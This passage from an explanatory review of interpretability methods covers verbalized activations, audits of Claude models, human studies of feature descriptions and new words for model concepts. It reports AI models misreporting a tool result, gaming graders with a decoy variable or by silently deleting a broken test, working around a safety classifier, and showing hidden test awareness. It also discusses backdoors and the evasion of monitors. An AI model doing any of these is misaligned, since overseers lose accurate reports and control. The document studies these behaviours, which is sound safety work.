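| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The training included CHIVE-style questions, but they probably contributed little to the 0.907 score, since the observer had already scored 0.904 after training on simpler questions. They seem to have mattered more when the observer reasoned before answering. In that setting, reinforcement learning on CHIVE-style and multiple-choice questions raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the score of another model that read the transcript.

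The researchers take the low scores in the last row as evidence that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internal states, a benefit that Karvonen and colleagues' test had not found. But a third outside model scored 0.828 without any of this training, which weakens the comparison, because the two trained models may have been poor monitors or learned badly from the data. Karvonen and colleagues' design, in which each model predicts both itself and the other, better separates these possibilities, though it used smaller models and a different task.

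Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor with other methods. Asking the assistant directly now scored 0.892 instead of 0.776, and the activation oracle improved too. The researchers don't know why, and they advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which could teach the assistant to evade the observer. They tested only yes/no judgements, had only 40 examples of cheating on programming tasks, and didn't test model organisms with hidden objectives. A correct yes or no from the observer can warn an auditor about a particular answer, but it doesn't describe what the model's activations or weights represent.

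## Use in safety audits of released models

When a developer examines a new model before release, nobody knows what there is to find, so researchers have to use other methods to check what a description suggests. Anthropic has published several such cases from its work on Claude models, mostly in system cards, the long safety reports it issues with new models. The descriptions come from the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic at first called the verbalizer an activation oracle, although it doesn't answer questions.

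### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one prompt, a distressed user wrote that their mother was sleeping in the next room and that they were sitting there drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the description of the model's internal numbers at the word "next" mentioned Russian, and the one at "sitting" included "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". Both words come before "vodka", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

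The researchers then searched the descriptions of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, references to the right language appeared long before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to be looking for signs of the user's "real" native language, even where there were hardly any. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found matching training examples.

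This is the best-supported published case, because the faulty examples exist independently of any tool for reading activations. The verbalizer started as an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, so it may have had the same tendency to suspect that users were Russian. The SAE feature doesn't have this problem. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

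Nobody had asked the verbalizer about Russian, so its descriptions can't be the result of a leading question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to trace "answer thrashing" to training data. In one example, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave the answer 48 although its calculations kept producing 24. But the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, so the descriptions added less in this case.

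### A misreported tool result

Opus 4.6 also sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, the user asked it to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which raised the question of whether it was deliberately deceiving the user.

The researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each active SAE feature influences the others and the model's output on a particular prompt. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the question. When the model wrote its report, this feature had more influence than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's result. So the model had calculated an answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's answer.

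The descriptions fit this explanation. They mentioned deception only after the model gave the misreported answer, which suggests that it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" But one description said the assistant was trying to give "a subtly wrong answer". The answer was correct and only the implied claim about the tool was false, so someone who took the description literally would have misunderstood what the model did wrong.

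Anthropic's two accounts differ on what the descriptions contributed. The February system card reported that SAE features first led the auditors to suspect deception, the attribution graph supplied the innocent explanation, and the descriptions then supported the idea that the model associated its answer with deception afterwards. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the descriptions first and the graph as a check on them. Both accounts reach much the same conclusion, but if the February order is right, the auditors would probably have reached it without the descriptions.

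### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also represent a situation as a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model reads that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him or write that it suspected a test, but a description of its internal numbers included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

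Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure whether a model is aware of being tested. They pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls, and have the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grader model judges whether each description refers to a test. If any does, the model counts as aware in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader interprets the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions are true.

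The researchers applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. It exceeded 5% on 10 of them, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion. By comparison, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary use of Claude Code, a coding tool, within Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic also reports 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for Claude.ai conversations that users had allowed it to use for training. With only 50 coding transcripts, the true rate for that kind of use could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a score of 26% is clearly above the background rate but a score just above 5% is not.

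Nobody can observe what the model "really" represents, so the researchers made three comparisons in which awareness should rise or fall:

| Comparison | Expected effect on the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and ordinary use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for coding transcripts |
| Adding or subtracting a steering vector for "being tested" | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As expected on all six evaluations |
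| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

For the third comparison, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

These results also have a less interesting explanation. Steering changes the activations that the verbalizer receives, so the verbalizer may just be detecting the added vector. Rewriting a prompt makes it look less like a test to any reader, including a verbalizer that has recovered some of the surrounding text from the activation. One description that counted as aware was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", but recognising the style of GPQA, a well-known science benchmark, is different from expecting to be tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer,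 which works from a single activation, is less able to draw its own conclusions than a model that is asked afterwards whether the whole transcript came from a test. Asking the model also depends on it answering honestly. Given the comparisons, the measure probably tracks how test-like a situation is to the model, but they don't separate familiarity with a format from suspicion.

A score of 20% means that in 20% of transcripts, at least one of 50 descriptions refers to a test, not that the model considers a test 20% likely. The number 50 is arbitrary, but it affects the score. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, using 10 descriptions per transcript would flag about 10% of transcripts, using 50 would flag 39%, and using 200 would flag 87%, with no change in the model. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

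Even comparisons can mislead when the signs of awareness are concentrated in one place. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly expressed suspicion. Responses run to thousands of tokens, and the suspicion takes up only a small part. If it took up 100 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time. But sampling can't fully explain the low score, because the descriptions of tokens next to the expressed suspicion didn't mention it either. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

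To test whether this awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed an internal direction for "being tested" in Opus 4.6. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately in its automated audits, especially cooperation with misuse, but blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. The model may therefore be somewhat more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests, but awareness of a test does not seem to be what keeps it from blackmail.

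For its next audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the activation just before each reply instead of activations at random tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports some awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns, compared with about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions. These figures count turns, so they can't be compared with the Opus 4.6 figures, which count transcripts. A probe for evaluation awareness, built from activations on prompts that did and didn't mention a test, agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

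### Graders and rule-breaking

Much of a model's training consists of tasks graded by a program or another model, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos Preview's training transcripts. In one, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and put an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about grading, but the descriptions of its internal numbers mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and didn't report this. The descriptions mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

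Both cases have some evidence besides the descriptions. A careful reader of the transcripts might have suspected the same thing, because an unused variable with that name has no obvious innocent purpose and the prompt in the second case mentioned rewards. SAE features for knowingly breaking rules were active during the deletion, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. It was still inclined to trust the descriptions and to attribute the missing feature to the SAE, which may have been too small to learn it. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

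In one case, the descriptions gave a different impression from the SAE features. A safety classifier had stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model then tried to leave a place where the user could add the flag. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, which might suggest that the model thought it was doing something wrong, but the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. One included "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concluded that the model represented itself as getting around a check but not as doing something wrong. A list of features can't easily show that distinction, although the verbalizer might also have made up the justification.

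By May, Anthropic was using descriptions on a much larger scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a check of tens of thousands of training episodes, again with 50 random tokens from each. In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its output had mentioned. In 0.5% of episodes, a second classifier judged that the model was trying to exploit the grader, though this figure includes episodes whose prompts referred to grading.

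Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The rates are averages over training and may not apply to the finished model. They also can't easily be checked against the facts, because a grader really was scoring the episodes. Comparing them with rates from ordinary use would help show whether the model represents graders only when they exist. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness increases during training and is lower in deployment.

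### Selection, corroboration and the developer's account

Researchers tend to publish the cases in which a tool was informative. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how often descriptions led nowhere or suggested the wrong cause. Anthropic did count failures in its audit of the model with a planted reward-model bias. It reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. The NLA improved the results, but most attempts still failed, which readers could not tell from the Russian case alone.

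Selecting examples can also make the supporting evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic illustrates unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview with four transcripts chosen from those that both the descriptions and the probe had flagged, but the two methods agreed only weakly in general.

Corroborating evidence is most valuable when it comes from a source that doesn't share the verbalizer's possible errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that most of the evaluators in that audit come from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. The objection about shared assumptions applies strongly to the grader-awareness figures, since a copy of a Claude model writes the descriptions and Claude-based classifiers judge them. It applies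 much less to the language-switching case, where people could examine the faulty training examples directly.

Outsiders can't repeat any of these investigations, because they require Claude's activations and, for the language case, its training data. Anthropic developed the models and the tool, chose the transcripts and wrote the reports, so readers have to rely on its account of what it found and in what order. Anthropic did publish many of the doubts about the findings itself. The NLAs it has released are for open models, so other researchers can use them to test the method but not to check what it found in Claude.

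## Studies of human readers, and concepts that have no word

Descriptions are for people, but most of their scores come from judge models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers who study the internal parts of networks use human evaluation less than those in related areas of language processing. When they do use it, they usually show people activating examples and ask whether a description fits. Someone can agree that a description fits without being able to use it, so asking people to make predictions from it, as Barez and colleagues recommend, is a better test.

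### People predicting what activates a visual unit

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) traces such tests to Borowski and colleagues (2021). Participants saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then had to pick which of two new images also activated it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 80 units in each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

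People can pass this test by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn and so does one of the new images, the other is probably the answer. To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but participants were right 60.0% of the time for one model, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with more than 26 points to ResNet-50's 23. Each baseline has a margin of error of about two points, so the new order isn't certain either.

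In Colin and colleagues' own test, participants study an SAE feature through nine strongly activating images, heatmaps of where it is active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then click where they expect it to be active in a new image, so they can't answer by eliminating a wrong option. A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, and other clicks score higher or lower depending on how the spot's activation ranks among the image's pixels. For example, if the average falls at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from there to the top and scores 0.75.

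The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but random clicks in this example would average only 0.40. Random clicks would average even less for features that are active in a small area, because more of the image is then below average. This should lower the scores of such features, yet models with more localised features scored higher, so the scoring rule probably didn't cause that result.

The analysis covered 377 participants and six models. A model trained to classify labelled images scored 86 out of 100, while four newer general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Performance on other tasks didn't predict the scores. In a second experiment, people described features in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions. The differences in confidence were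 small (3.38 to 3.68 out of 5), but they suggest that readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature.

### People using descriptions of language-model features

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions more directly in *SAEExplainer*. They gave three annotators descriptions of 50 features each, with two texts per feature. One text activated the feature strongly, and the other was similar in meaning but didn't activate it at all. Guessing which text activated the feature would give 25 correct choices.

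| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default descriptions | 31.00 |
| Activation oracle | 31.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

SAEExplainer is a model that describes a feature from its direction. During its training, another model writes texts from several candidate descriptions, and the descriptions whose texts activate the feature most strongly become the preferred examples. People chose correctly 87% of the time using SAEExplainer's descriptions and 62% of the time using the default ones, so better descriptions can help readers a lot.

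With at most 150 judgements per method, the six-point lead over Claude could be chance, but the 25-point lead over the default descriptions is too large to be chance. The test also used only strongly activating texts, so a description would not score lower for leaving out weaker triggers. Given Colin and colleagues' result, it would be worth having another group choose without any description, in case the texts alone hint at the answer.

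In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose used no descriptions. They did the intruder detection task themselves, picking the intruder from five passages at a time. Across 56 features of a very small language model, they were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This rose to 78% when the other four passages were the ones that activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

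Paulo and Belrose question the assumption that a feature is interpretable only if its meaning fits into a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell what activates it from what doesn't. By this standard, some features with bad labels may still be interpretable.

### Agreement between judge models and people

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores ranked the features much as theirs did, with a correlation of 0.85. On a smaller set, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, so Claude agreed with a person about as well as another person would. Claude mostly scored features lower than people did, which suggests it wasn't relying on patterns people can't see. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people less, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with Claude's 0.84 on a slightly different measure.

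*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a larger comparison for image models. Paid online workers received a description and 15 images at a time, and marked the images that contained the concept. They covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions for $720. Scores based on their answers ranked five labelling methods in the same order as an automatic score, but were lower, perhaps because the workers made mistakes. Automatic scores may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods even when their absolute values are too high.

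Researchers and a grader model agreed on 97% of 186 NLA descriptions, but this result covers much less, because they only had to decide whether each description referred to a test. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the main difficulty was telling direct references to a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. The researchers and the grader disagreed on about six descriptions, which could matter because a transcript counts as aware if even one of its descriptions is flagged. But the grader flagged only 2 of the 50 coding transcripts, which had 2,500 descriptions in total, so false alarms on ordinary text must be much rarer than 3%.

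For the audit of the model with a planted reward-model bias, two researchers also graded 22 reports by hand. They adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, so the match isn't independent evidence that the grader is accurate. Neither check measures whether NLA descriptions help a reader. To test that, researchers could give one group of people the transcript and another group the transcript with descriptions, then compare how well the two groups predict the model's behaviour. The CHIVE experiments did this with predictor models instead of people, and the descriptions didn't help.

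### Teaching chess concepts without words

A network may also use concepts that people have no word for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They wanted to know whether top players could learn these concepts.

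AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a position, along with several worse ones, and looked for a direction whose dot product with the activations was higher for the preferred continuation at every step. They also minimized the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries, which tends to set most entries to zero. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 1) in a worse one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives dot products of 2 and 1, so it distinguishes the two continuations using only one of the three numbers.

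To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- A concept had to be teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
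- A concept had to be new. The researchers tried to rebuild its direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 18 would pass both filters. A direction that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some person may still have had the idea it represents.

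Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the study also tested how well people can predict a network's behaviour.

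All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. One of the four went from 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, while another went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

What the grandmasters learned is less clear. The study included a comparison with random positions for the network students but not for the grandmasters. Studying any of AlphaZero's games might have encouraged them to look for strange moves, which would have helped with these puzzles whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants.

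One of the concepts shows why words were of little use. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The weakness later makes a queen sacrifice possible. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit much good chess, and they concede that it may not capture the whole idea. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

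Other chess networks also seem to move away from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they might store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

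### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples because they were already experts and each puzzle had a definite answer. For language models, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words that people and models can share. The paper's premise is that people and models divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. In 2017, for example, researchers found a unit whose activation tracked whether a review was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the unit represents.

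A useful word also has to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often, and it can combine with other words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may be able to describe any concept, but they say this would be too cumbersome, like having to define "house" every time one mentioned a house. This concession weakens the claim in their title, because if long descriptions are possible, new words make understanding easier but aren't necessary for it. They also acknowledge that people would have to learn what a new word means.

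They argue that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between models' concepts and ours, in reply to another objection, that the gap will close as models improve. AlphaZero supports their argument, at least for chess.

Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. In one experiment, they taught Google's Gemma a word for the answers that Gemma itself rated highly. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. The "not good" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was a refusal on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, so the word revealed something about how Gemma rates answers.

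In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested seven new words for simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's answer, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, while the first synonym that Gemma suggested closed only 25%. One word made Gemma use "like" more often, but Gemma couldn't fully describe it. The word closed the whole gap, while the description closed only 32%.

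Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, made sense only to models. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Denamganaï's proof had shown that a description can work perfectly between two models while misleading a person. "Lack" is a mild but real example, and it appeared without any training to produce a code.

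Plug-in evaluation can also give a description a high score for the wrong reason. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers mentioned truncated sentences and missing words. A prompt asking for those would probably produce answers that a judge marks as wrong, but a person reading the description would not expect fluent, complete answers with false content. All seven concepts also already have ordinary names. The experiments show that a model can learn a new word for a human concept, but apart from Gemma's concept of a good answer, they provide little evidence that new words can teach people a model's concepts.

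### Information a model can't put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a different worry, that activations may contain information in a form the model can't express. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name its trigger even though other methods can detect the trigger in the network. Because an NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the model, it may have the same limitation.

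Goel and colleagues' adapter never reported a three-digit code correctly, even though writing one down takes no special vocabulary. This kind of failure matters more for safety than missing words do, because someone who plants a backdoor is likely to choose a trigger that is hard to find.

*LoRAcles* reports some success at naming triggers that depend on meaning, so one method may be able to name a trigger that another can't. But the result doesn't extend to arbitrary codes. An auditor would still have to test any trigger that a LoRAcle names, which is easy to do by putting the trigger in a prompt and checking whether the behaviour appears.

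### How complete a translation has to be

One reply to all these limits is that a translation only has to serve a purpose, just as people explain their decisions without listing every cause. Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed new words, count a word as successful if it lets people communicate something useful, such as how to get the answers they want.

How well this reply works depends on what the description is for. "Lack" is a useful word for someone who wants short answers from Gemma, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what Gemma represents. Anthropic's researchers needed the descriptions that mentioned Russian only to find the faulty training data, which they could then check directly, so it didn't matter what else the descriptions left out. An auditor who wants to rule out a backdoor can't ignore such omissions, because the trigger may be in the part that nobody has translated.
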